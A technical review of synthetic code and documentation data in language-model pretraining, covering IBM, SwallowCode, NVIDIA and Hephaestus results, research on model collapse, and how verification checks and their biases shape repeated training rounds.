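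Capital letters alone probably don't explain a loss of this size, because they would have to make the model fail nearly every task it could previously solve. The prompt also asked for descriptive names, so the model may have learned to replace any unclear name. It still seems to have kept its ability to solve the tasks. Gupta and colleagues trained one copy of the same starting model on 600 billion tokens of the mixture without raw code and another on 600 billion tokens of raw code, then fine-tuned both on 5 million Python tasks. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on the mixture scored lower on MBPP, at 43.9% against 52.9%. Afterwards it scored higher on both MBPP, at 63.2% against 57.4%, and HumanEval, at 83.5% against 76.8%.

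The mistake would be more serious in the documentation loop, because code has to use a library's exact names. The usual way to get a logger in Python is logging.getLogger, which breaks the official style. A model with a strong habit of changing names to fit that style could write logging.get_logger, which doesn't exist. Running each synthetic pair would keep that call out of the corpus, but a model could still learn the habit from thousands of correct examples that follow the style.

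With 20% raw code in the training mixture, the MBPP score recovered to within six points of the raw-only score, the HumanEval score didn't change, and the win rate on a new test of developer tasks fell only from 6.5% to 5.5%. The raw code replaced some of the rewritten code and developer tasks, so part of the recovery may have come from having less rewritten code.

Repeating the rewritten code made the model worse. After five passes over that code, it scored 35.4% on HumanEval and 4.0% on MBPP. One pass over the mixture of all five kinds, which had about the same number of tokens as the five passes, gave 46.3% and 43.9%. Variety helped more than repetition, as it did for facts in Active Reading.

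Results from training on each kind of data separately give some support for checking synthetic code by running it. About 10 billion tokens of questions and answers, which were checked this way, raised the model to 42.7% on HumanEval. Rewritten files took 125 billion tokens to reach 41.5%, and 200 billion tokens of developer tasks reached only 32.3%. But the question-and-answer templates deliberately imitate tests like HumanEval, and Gupta and colleagues didn't train on the 28% that failed the check or on an unfiltered set, so the gain may come from the format rather than the check.

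The synthetic mixture outscored the raw code on HumanEval, 40.2% to 31.1%, but the raw code did better on MBPP, 52.9% to 38.6%. In its announcement, IBM simplifies these results, stating that 100 billion tokens of synthetic code did better than 600 billion tokens of real code. The company also expects the data to improve Granite 4.2, the next version of its models.

### SwallowCode and NVIDIA's code data

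IBM's rewriting step builds on earlier work by Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, who made a dataset of 16.1 billion tokens called SwallowCode. They decided against having a model invent programs from scratch, because they expected too little variety, and had it improve existing Python files instead. Their pipeline has four stages:

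1. Drop files that Python can't compile. This removed 9.7% of about 41 million files.
2. Drop files that score below 7 out of 10 in Pylint, a program that checks Python code for bad style and likely mistakes. This removed another 34.3%.
3. Have Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, rewrite each file in a uniform style with clear names and documentation.
4. Have the same model rewrite it again so that it runs on its own, uses efficient algorithms and does something worth learning from.

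They continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 billion tokens, of which 16% was Python code, and compared the effect of each stage. The two filters together added one or two points on HumanEval. The style rewrite added 7 to 9 points, and the second rewrite another 5 or 6. Training on the finished dataset gave a score 17 points higher than training on Stack-Edu, a collection of filtered but unmodified code. Using a model to score each file and dropping the poor ones added less than a point, although it took nearly as much computing as the rewriting.

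These gains are large given that no program checked the text after the model wrote it, because both filters ran on the human code before the rewriting. Fujii and colleagues found that models trained on the style-rewritten files tried to import nonexistent libraries and called undefined functions. In response, they added the second rewrite, which copies missing functions into the file or otherwise removes the need for them. This reduces the errors but also removes some of the calls to outside libraries, which the documentation loop is supposed to teach.

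Fujii and colleagues' models also lost about 10 points on MBPP because of renaming. They concluded that the test no longer measured programming ability and left it out of all their comparisons. Their explanation is probably right, but a reader who saw only the HumanEval scores would have missed this side effect, which IBM's researchers later found to be large.

NVIDIA used the method on a larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its report on a model pretrained on 25 trillion tokens, describes synthetic code that Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote from public source files. NVIDIA had Qwen rewrite all of the company's Python code, using Fujii and colleagues' prompts and one of its own, and translate all of it into C++. Qwen also wrote question-and-answer pairs, student-teacher dialogues and code reviews. NVIDIA checked the rewritten files for syntax errors and used Pylint to see whether the code had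 improved, but neither check runs the program. The report states that the translated C++ improved the pretrained model's C++, but gives no figure.

For the same corpus, NVIDIA also had a large Qwen model read passages from science documents and write a difficult question inspired by each. Unlike in the loop, the same model then answered each question without seeing the passage again. NVIDIA cleaned up the answers and limited their length, but describes no test of whether they were right. Answering without the passage may work for established science, which the model already knows, but for a new library the passage would be the only source of correct answers.

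NVIDIA had added web pages translated into English to that corpus. After it had started training the main model on them, it found that its quality filter had given high scores to advertisements and everyday chat. It removed about 10.6% of the tokens from the version it published, which slightly improved scores in a separate test, but the main model's training data had already included them.

Other developers have since used NVIDIA's data, and in one case made the check stricter. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a report on models that generate text by gradually filling in blanks, describes testing one set of NVIDIA's solutions against the examples in their docstrings, the short descriptions inside Python functions. If a docstring shows a function returning 3 for a certain input, the program must return 3 for that input. The same model may have written both the code and the example, so both may contain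 the same mistake. The test still catches more errors than a syntax check, and later users can run it without access to the model that generated the code.

### Better rewriters and worse training data

To test how much the quality of the rewriter matters, Gupta and colleagues also had two small Google models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and with 1 billion parameters, rewrite the Python files. They continued pretraining their 3-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of each version, and did the same with SwallowCode and NVIDIA's rewritten code. They also used gpt-oss-120b to compare samples of IBM's versions with samples of NVIDIA's, and the last column shows how often it preferred IBM's.

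| Rewriter | HumanEval | MBPP | Judge prefers it to NVIDIA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (IBM's standard version) | 34.1% | 5.6% | 94% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 38.4% | 63.0% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 32.9% | 57.7% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 (SwallowCode) | 43.9% | 43.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B (NVIDIA) | 48.2% | 64.0% | – |

The judge strongly preferred the code from gpt-oss-20b, but the model trained on that code did far worse on both tests. The judge rated the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's rewrites as less correct than NVIDIA's, but the model trained on them was almost level with NVIDIA's on MBPP. These results give reason to doubt any filter that relies on a model's opinion of training data quality, including the one that selected IBM's 62 million developer tasks. Agreement among judges doesn't help much here, because two others, from Alibaba and Google,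 also preferred the gpt-oss-20b code to NVIDIA's.

Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that capable models standardise code too strictly, while weak ones leave the original names and habits in place. The NVIDIA row doesn't fit this explanation well, because Qwen3 32B is larger than gpt-oss-20b, yet its rewrites scored highest on both tests. A model's habits and the wording of its prompt seem to matter at least as much as its size. Fujii and colleagues also asked for a standard style in their two-stage prompts, some of which NVIDIA reused, so asking for a standard style doesn't by itself destroy variety.

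A model trained on a mixture of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's rewrites, the sandbox-checked questions and answers, and 5% raw code scored 48.7% on HumanEval and 64.5% on MBPP. Gupta and colleagues count this as a win over NVIDIA's data, though the lead on HumanEval is one task. The lead is clearer on a version of MBPP with more tests per task, at 53.4% against 46.6%.

Adding raw code didn't help every dataset. Adding 5% raw code to SwallowCode raised the MBPP score from 43.4% to 58.2% but cut the HumanEval score from 43.9% to 37.2%. Adding it to NVIDIA's code lowered both scores. The right share depends on what the rewriting did to the code, so a developer who copies the 20% figure from IBM's experiment without testing it could lose as much as they gain.

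### Documentation that models wrote themselves

Documentation is the only ingredient in the loop that people write, but *Hephaestus* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used models to write some of that too. The researchers, at Amazon and Georgia Tech, wanted a pretraining corpus that covers many APIs for agents, which are systems in which a language model plans a task and calls functions to carry it out. They gathered documentation for more than 1,400 public APIs and from official sites, including Python's manual. Because this covered too few functions, they also collected code that calls third-party libraries and had several models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, use it to write the missing API documentation and usage examples.

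Writing documentation from code reverses the loop's writing step and carries a higher risk of error. A snippet shows how one programmer called a function. It may not show the optional parameters, the errors the function can raise or what changed in the last version, so the model has to leave these out or guess. One published example documents a class called ConvBNActivationBlock, which combines three standard parts of a neural network, and much of the description could come from the name alone. Jiang and colleagues describe careful quality control for the web pages in their corpus, which tested whether each page was about APIs and agents. They describe no step that compared the synthetic documentation with the real library.

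They collected 103 billion tokens covering 76,537 APIs and continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B in two stages, first on everything and then on the best material alone. To judge the effect, they gave the resulting model and the original Llama the same fine-tuning:

- On the second version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model writes the right function call, the score rose from 62.1% to 70.8%.
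- On AgentBench, a set of longer tasks such as operating a database or shopping on a website, the combined score rose from 2.07 to 2.29.

The corpus as a whole clearly helped. Both models had the same fine-tuning, so the gain must come from continued pretraining. The contribution of the synthetic documentation is unknown because no version of the model was trained without it. When Jiang and colleagues left out the related web pages they had retrieved, the leaderboard score fell to 49.9%, so those pages produced much of the gain.

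The tests also measure something different from what the loop needs. Jiang and colleagues give the model the definitions of the available functions with each task, so it can do well by following them even if it remembers nothing about the 76,537 APIs in its corpus. Fine-tuning alone can teach a model to follow definitions, as the NovelAPIBench results also suggest. ToolACE-8B, a version of Llama fine-tuned for function calls, scored 91.4% on the same leaderboard, although it did worse on AgentBench (1.48).

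### How much synthetic text to mix in

Jiang and colleagues chose their mixture by training small models, with 45 to 650 million parameters, on different shares of agent data. They fitted the loss with a formula from research on how performance changes with scale:

L = c + k·x^α

x is the share of agent data, and c, k and α are numbers the researchers fit to the results. They concluded that about 36% agent data was best, with the rest split about equally between ordinary text and code. The formula alone can't produce that optimum, because for given values of k and α it either only rises or only falls as x grows. The best share has to come from the measured points or from weighing agent skills against general knowledge, which they tested separately.

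Hui and colleagues had tested mixtures more directly for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. A corpus of pure code gave the best results on their two groups of coding tests, 49.8 and 40.3. A mixture of 70% code, 20% general text and 10% maths scored 48.3 and 38.3, but raised the score on a school maths test from 23.8 to 64.5 and on a general knowledge test from 42.8 to 62.9. They chose the second mixture and write that it beat mixtures with more code, which is true of the average over all tests but not of the coding tests alone. The ratios don't separate synthetic code from human code, so they don't show how much of the code should be synthetic.

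The share of synthetic code in training data varies widely. In the corpus described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), NVIDIA's five sets of synthetic code came to about 413 billion tokens, which the model was trained on twice. They made up about 3.5% of all its training tokens and roughly a quarter of the code. The small training mixture in *dQwen3.5* was half code, and four of the same five sets made up 20% of the whole mixture.

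The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, for which DatologyAI, the company behind BeyondWeb, generated over 8 trillion. About 800 billion of those were code, and most of the rest were rephrased web pages. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model with a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens, describes synthetic code as a useful complement to raw code, particularly for smaller mixture-of-experts models, which need more varied data. NVIDIA has continued the practice with a third version of its collection, *Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3*.

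### Stronger checks on smaller sets

The same companies check synthetic data much more strictly when they use it for fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Coder's fine-tuning set, Hui and colleagues built a sandbox for several programming languages that generates unit tests and records whether each program passes them. It accepts only self-contained code, such as a solution to an algorithm problem. The only check the Qwen2.5-Coder report describes for the synthetic pretraining data is that the code runs.

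For some of its fine-tuning data, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-R1 translate 21,000 pieces of code from PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, into code for its graphics chips. The company kept only translations that compiled and gave the same numbers as the original. Because the expected result comes from the original program, a misreading by the generator can't also affect the test. NVIDIA also turned 580,000 theorems from online discussions into about 550,000 formal statements in Lean. A model then wrote proofs for them, with up to four attempts at each and eight rounds of corrections. This produced 920,000 records of proofs that Lean accepted, and NVIDIA selected 300,000 of them.

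Cost probably explains part of the difference, since the pretraining sets are thousands of times larger, but IBM ran 4 million programs three times each on 12 machines, using 288 sandboxes in parallel, so cost can't be the whole explanation. The harder problem is that most of the text in these pretraining collections has no expected result to compare with. A program could test whether a rewritten file behaves like the original if the original runs, but Gupta and colleagues found that public code often can't run because files it depends on are missing. Reviews, conversations and explanations don't produce any output to test.

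## How errors behave when the loop repeats

Some wrong text reaches the training corpus in every pipeline described so far, and one round of training can tolerate a lot of it, as PriCoder's unfiltered pairs showed. But when the loop repeats, as intended, the model that learned from the faulty text writes the next batch and may repeat its old mistakes while making new ones. Researchers have studied this mostly under the name model collapse, in experiments with small models and ordinary text or images. None of the experiments below used code written from documentation.

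### Replacing the old data or keeping it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on a set of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning that it was as unsure about the next token as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely ones. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned a new model on that output alone. They repeated the process, training each model on the output of the one before it.

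Later generations of the model did worse on real Wikipedia text. When the prompt was a passage about medieval church building, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition doubled the perplexity. But when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

One reason is that a limited sample can miss rare things. Suppose one programming example in 10,000 uses a certain function, and a generator writes 10,000 examples. The chance that none of them uses the function is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those examples can't learn the function, and neither can later models trained only on its output. The documentation loop has some protection because the manual is a seed document in every round, which brings the function back as long as the developer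 makes sure the generator covers every entry.

Shumailov and colleagues discarded nearly all the old data in each round, which developers don't do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared that design with one that keeps all the data. They pretrained tiny models on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. In one series the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other they were added. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

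| Training data | GPT-2 with 9 million parameters | Llama 2 with 126 million |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories, first model | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| Replaced each round, fourth model | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| Replaced each round by a growing amount, fourth model | 2.18 | not tested |
| Replaced each round, tenth model | 2.91 | not tested |
| Kept and added to, fourth model | 1.74 | 1.59 |

When loss rises from 1.82 to 2.91, the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 16% to about 5%. Keeping the old stories prevented the decline and slightly improved the models.

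The decline was much steeper at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. At a temperature of 0.3, the loss of the tenth model in the "replaced" series rose to 9.85. Developers often use low temperatures for code to reduce errors, so the loop could decline in the same way. The "original" stories were also written by models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the favourable series contained no human text.

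Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. If E is the error of the first model, and each model fits data generated by the one before it, the error of the nth model is

- E · n when the new data replace the old
- E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) when the new data join the old

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many rounds follow. Batch i makes up only 1/i of the corpus when it arrives, so its random error is scaled by 1/i and its squared error by 1/i². Replacing the data each round with an ever larger synthetic set slows the growth to roughly the logarithm of n but doesn't stop it.

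The image experiments were less reassuring. A face generator's error still rose slowly when the team kept the old data, and details such as glasses became rarer in its pictures.

### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as a rise in average error on real data, which may be any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Four concern the model's output, which may lose variety, blur distinct kinds of data together, drop rare cases or include things that the real data never contained. The eighth is a change in how much additional data helps.

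Two teams therefore interpreted the same graph differently. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and synthetic faces. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error rose, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the curve showed that collapse was avoided, because the error stopped rising.

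Shumailov and colleagues' work has a similar problem. An earlier version defined collapse as losing rare cases and then blurring distinct ones, but its proof concerned an error that grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this error comes from the average drifting at random, not from the loss of rare cases. In that version's language experiment, perplexity rose, fell again and settled 12.5–50% above the first model's. Shumailov and colleagues still counted this as collapse because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced.

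Schaeffer, also a lead author of the experiment with the kept stories, and his co-authors expect that average error won't explode as long as developers keep real data and add to it. They do expect models to lose rare cases, and say that nobody knows how many or how fast. They calculate that total collapse, where a model can produce only one thing, would take so long that developers could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. Rare cases disappear long before that, so the calculation gives little reassurance about the loop.

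*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse in a single sequence of models instead of the average over many, since a developer can afford to train only one sequence. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) focuses on the source of synthetic data. In its mathematical setting, a model can train entirely on synthetic data and remain sound if the model that wrote the data learned only from stable sources.

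The two definitions of model collapse, out of eight, that matter most for a corpus about software are the loss of rare functions and the appearance of invented ones. An average over all text can hide both. Schaeffer and colleagues also base their optimism on the whole web, where human text remains plentiful. For a library released last month, the only human text in the corpus may be one manual. EntiGraph generated about 350 tokens for each token of its source documents. At that ratio, a corpus that is 97% human overall can be more than 99% synthetic on the subject the loop is supposed to teach.

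### A small calculation of compounding errors

The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it separates the effects of human text and of the check. Suppose that a share h of the statements in human text is wrong, that a model reproduces the errors of its corpus, and that each round of writing and training adds further errors, a. If a share s of the corpus comes from the previous model, whose error is e, the next model's error is

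(1 − s)·h + s·e + a

After many rounds, the error rate settles at h + a/(1 − s), where h is the error rate of human text, a is the error added each round and s is the synthetic share of the corpus. If h is 5% and a is 2 percentage points, the error rate settles at 9% when half the corpus is synthetic and at 25% when nine tenths is. With no human text, it grows by two points every round.

Adding a check that passes wrong answers at one-fifth the rate of right ones reduces the share of wrong answers in the synthetic text from e to 0.2e/(1 − 0.8e) before training.

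| Synthetic share of the corpus | Final error without a check | Final error with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 3.1% |
| 1 | no limit | 2.5% |

With the check, more synthetic text means fewer errors, because the check filters only the synthetic text, while the human text keeps its 5% error rate. The check can be fairly weak. If it passed wrong answers at half the rate of right ones, the error rate at s = 0.9 would still settle at 4.6%. This tolerance matters because the false accept rate tends to rise as generators improve, as it did with GPT-4 on HumanEval.

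The dangerous errors are those the check can't detect, such as when the model misreads a question and repeats the misreading in its own test. These errors pass at the same rate as right answers, so they follow the formula without the check. If a quarter of new errors are undetectable, they add half a point per round, and at s = 0.9 they alone settle at 5 points or slightly more. That is more than all the errors in the 3.1% example, even though the check can still detect most new errors.

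Keeping old data also protects less against such errors than Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof suggests. Their bound depends on each round's errors being random, so that they partly cancel. Suppose instead that every model misreads manuals in the same way, and that the corpus keeps the human text and every synthetic batch in equal amounts. The error of the nth model is then

h + a·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

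With the same numbers and no check, that gives 10.9% for the tenth model and 15.4% for the hundredth. The sum grows slowly but has no upper limit.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that a model passes on all its errors, because the generator in the loop has the manual in its prompt. A model that remembers the wrong rule for round() can still copy the right one from the page. Inherited errors should matter more for questions that go beyond the page, because the model has to fill the gap from memory.

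### Why repeated rounds drift towards the checker

A real check also has biases, and repeating the loop trains them into the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this for linear regression, where the aim is to estimate a list of numbers, θ\*, that turns a question x into an answer y, with some random noise. A first model estimates the list from a little real data. It then writes synthetic answers, a checker accepts or rejects each one, the next model learns only from the accepted answers, and the cycle repeats.

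The checker doesn't know θ\* exactly. It has its own best guess, θc, and a radius r that states how far from the guess the truth might be. It accepts an answer if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r·‖x‖ + σc

The left side is the gap between the written answer and the checker's answer. The right side is the tolerance, which grows with the checker's uncertainty r and the size of the question ‖x‖ and includes an allowance σc for noise. A small r makes the checker strict. The checker's bias is the distance between θc and θ\*.

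One round changes the error in three ways. Writing only a limited number of answers adds random error, which shrinks as more answers are accepted. Rejecting answers far from the checker's guess reduces the random error that the first model has because its data set was small. If the guess is off, the accepted answers are off in the same direction, which adds systematic error. Rejection therefore trades variance (random error) for bias (systematic error). A round helps when the checker is accurate enough and passes enough answers for the reduction in random error to outweigh the two added errors.

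Over many rounds, the models take on the checker's bias. Yi and colleagues proved that, if the number of accepted answers keeps growing, the models converge on θc, the checker's estimate, whether or not it is right. Apart from noise, each round multiplies the expected squared distance to that estimate by at most ρ², where ρ is less than 1. If ρ were 0.8, ten rounds would leave at most about 1% of the original squared distance. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change the endpoint.

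Suppose the true value is 10, and a checker whose own estimate is 10.5 accepts anything from 9.5 to 11.5. The first model's estimate is 9, and it writes values scattered around 9 with a standard deviation of 1. The checker rejects most of them, and the rest average about 10.1, so the second model, trained on those values, is much more accurate than the first. But the third model's estimate is about 10.4 and the fourth's is about 10.5, where the estimates level off. A developer who evaluated only the second model would conclude that the method worked and miss the later drift away from the true value.

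An unbiased checker would bring the models to the truth over repeated rounds, but one round would not be enough, even with unlimited synthetic data. A checker with a small bias improves the model at first, and then the gains stall or reverse. A large bias makes the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. Without a checker, a larger synthetic set can keep the error from growing, but it does not bring the model closer to the truth.

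The checker in this loop consists of the tool and the tests. If the tool is a Python 2.7 sandbox, repeated rounds would make each later model more confident in the outdated answer to round(2.5). The theorem doesn't quite fit the tests, because Yi and colleagues assume that the checker stays the same, whereas a model that writes its own tests changes the checker slightly each round. Such a checker can drift along with the generator, which seems worse than a fixed bias because there is no stable point to measure the drift against.

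They tested the predictions on two more realistic tasks. For the first, they trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. In each round, a second network picked the 10% of new images that looked most real. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real digits scored 17.56. Without the second network's selection, the images deteriorated badly.

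The strongest checker had been trained on the 60,000 real digits, so the new information came from those digits. Checkers trained on fewer digits brought smaller gains, which stopped early or reversed. The team also suspects that the checker limited variety by rejecting too many hard-to-draw digits. The unit tests in the loop may likewise limit variety by rejecting too many hard questions.

For the second task, the team fine-tuned SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, to summarise news articles, using an eighth of the human-written summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the whole training set, and the next version trained on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without the selection, scores hovered around the starting point and did not collapse, so the check produced gains in this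 experiment but was not what prevented collapse. The check relied on a correct human summary for every article, whereas a new library usually comes with no correct answers to compare with.

### How good and how strict a check must be

Two other studies ask what kind of check is enough. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, considered questions with two possible answers and an unlimited supply of synthetic examples. Let w be the share of generated answers that are wrong, and let t and f be the shares of right and wrong answers that the check accepts, as in the purity formula. They proved that the trained model is perfect if

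w < 1/(1 + f/t)

and wrong about everything if w is larger. Rearranged, the condition means that more than half of the accepted answers must be right. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the check can handle a generator that is wrong up to 90% of the time. With f = 0.4, the limit is 69%. A generator that gets only 20% of its answers about a new library right would be fine with the first check and hopeless with the second.

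The jump from perfect to useless occurs in the idealised setting, where all wrong answers agree and the majority wins. Wrong answers to an open question are usually scattered, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. But if a generator makes the same mistake most of the time, such as giving 3 for round(2.5), the idealised setting describes the outcome better.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. After training on 200,000 examples, the model gave an answer within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers per question, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the model often failed to identify it, and the candidate it rated highest was right only 19.2% of the time.

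A new model trained on ten million of the generator's unchecked answers did worse than the generator. A perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy. Imperfect checks that kept every right answer broke even when they let through a little over half of the wrong ones. Since the generator was wrong about 80% of the time, the formula would have required a stricter check that rejects three quarters of the wrong answers. A looser check may have been enough because wrong eigenvalues are scattered, unlike wrong answers to a yes-or-no question.

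Without a tool to check the data, using a stronger model to select it didn't necessarily help. For summaries written by Llama 2, selection by a fine-tuned Llama 3 worked about as well as picking at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries itself. Llama 2's own selection worked better than either. Feng and colleagues suggest this was because Llama 2 picked examples that were easy for it to learn. They recommend measuring t and f on a sample before training, which is useful for the loop too. All of their experiments stop after one round.

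In their October paper, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) found that a stricter check is not always better. They also used linear regression, but their checker has access to the truth and accepts any answer within a distance δ of it. The generator adds random noise of size σ to its answers, much as a language model does when its sampling temperature is above zero.

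If the generator's answers vary (σ) by more than the check tolerates (δ), chance has corrected the model's mistake in some of the accepted answers, and the next model learns from them. In the best case, the error inherited from the first model is multiplied by roughly (δ/σ)⁴, so if δ is half of σ, about a sixteenth of the error remains. If the generator hardly varies its answers, a strict check accepts them only on questions the model already gets right, and training on those teaches it almost nothing.

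If a generator always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every attempt fails the check and the question drops out of the corpus. Haluptzok and colleagues reduced this problem by generating 128 attempts per puzzle. If the answers are too noisy, most fail and too few remain to learn from.

A stricter check can also increase error when training changes only part of the model, a common way to save compute. The frozen parts keep their errors, and a stricter check leaves fewer examples from which the other parts can learn to compensate. In Sheen and Zhou's simulations, the error first fell and then rose as the check tightened. They also found that when the whole model changes over repeated rounds, a check that is tight compared with the noise shrinks the first model's error by a constant factor each round, while a loose one can't shrink it quickly. Their checker has no bias, however, so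 their rounds can converge to the truth, while Yi and colleagues' rounds converge to the checker's estimate.

### Evidence from large single rounds

Synthetic text has helped in most large pretraining experiments, although the theory and the small experiments make repeated training sound risky. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For the first kind, the model rephrased web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers. For the second, it wrote new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

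With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no better than web text. The best share of synthetic text converged on about 30%, below the 60–80% that Niklaus and colleagues found with a different measure and different text. The web pages were unfiltered, so some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages.

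Textbook-style text was the exception. Models trained only on it, or on two parts textbook to one part web, did clearly worse than models trained on web pages. When textbook text made up a third of the data, it helped only after more than about 20 billion tokens of training, and for small models and small amounts of data the best share was below 5%. Kang and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with the predictions about collapse. A rephrased page keeps the content a person wrote, while a textbook chapter written from a few keywords depends on what the generator learned in training.

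Question-answer pairs written from a manual resemble rephrasing when the answer is on the page. When the question goes beyond the page, they are more like the textbooks, except that a tool may be able to check them. Kang and colleagues tested no synthetic code and applied only light filters, so their results don't show how much checking would narrow the gap between rephrasing and the textbooks.

Synthetic text can even help without a stronger teacher or an outside check. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, a paper by the first author of the EntiGraph work, describe a method with three steps:

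1. Find pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
2. Train a model that has already pretrained on this corpus to write one document of a pair when given the other.
3. Have that model write new documents from the whole corpus, and pretrain a new model on the real and synthetic documents together.

The two baselines were a model that repeated the real documents 20 times and a model that saw up to 20 times as much real text. Both processed the same number of tokens as the model trained with synthetic documents. In the largest experiment, which trained 6-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens, the model that repeated documents averaged 58.29% on question-answering tests. Synthetic documents raised that average by 1.32 points and additional real text by 2.26, so synthetic documents gave 58% of the gain from more real data. In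 two smaller experiments they gave 42% and 48%.

This is consistent with the argument that a model gains nothing from its own unfiltered output. The writer model had learned from real documents how one document relates to another, which ordinary pretraining misses. But the method didn't try to remove false statements, and an automated fact-check found errors in 6.5% of the synthetic documents in the largest test and 15.1% in the smallest, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

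Models got better at answering questions even though their corpus contained more falsehoods, so in a single round the gain from more varied text evidently outweighed the harm from the errors. In a second round, the writer would start from a corpus that contains those errors. Yang and colleagues found that larger writers made fewer errors, which may offset this, but they didn't run a second round.

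Kang and colleagues also stopped after one round, which they list as a limitation. One good round is little evidence of how the tenth will go, because better formatting and more variety help immediately, while errors build up over repeated rounds. In the calculation above, with nine tenths of the corpus synthetic and no check, the error rises from 7% to 8.8% after the first round and to about 19% after the tenth. Other gains could easily hide the rise to 8.8% in a benchmark average, but probably not the rise to 19%.

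The generator in a first round also learned mostly from human text. Mistral, for example, made the mistakes of a model trained on web text rather than on the output of earlier models. Even comparing Alibaba's successive Qwen models doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the loop, because each corpus also gained large amounts of other text.

In Yi and colleagues' single-number example, a slightly biased check makes the second model better and the later ones worse. A sound check would also improve the second model, so success in the first round doesn't show whether the check is biased. To find out, a developer would have to compare several generations on questions written without the generator or the check. Researchers could do this with just small models, a few manuals and a sandbox.

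## Answers that no tool can check

Errors that the check can't detect are the most likely to build up over repeated rounds. Some come from misread questions. Others arise because documentation leads to questions with little or nothing to run. This table sorts questions about requests, the Python library for fetching web pages, by what could settle the answer.

| Kind of question | Example | What could settle it |
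|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What happens if I call .json() on a page that isn't JSON? | Running it |
| Limits and defaults | How many redirects does requests follow before it gives up? | Running it, or looking up the default, which is 30 |
| Speed | Is one Session faster than 100 separate calls to the same site? | Timing it, though the result depends on the network |
| Security | Is it safe to turn off certificate checks with verify=False? | Partly an attack test, which can reveal a hole but can't rule out others |
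| Reasons | Why does requests have no timeout by default? | Only the developers' own account, if there is one |
| Advice | Should I use requests or urllib, which comes with Python? | Nothing, because it depends on the project |

The boundaries aren't sharp. Without a timeout, the requests library waits indefinitely for a server that never answers, but a sandbox that stops every program after 30 seconds can show only that it waited that long. The default value in the library's source code is better evidence than a run. An answer to the advice question usually contains claims that a program could test, such as that urllib needs no installation. A system could check those separately and leave only the conclusion unchecked, though none of the pipelines described so far does this.

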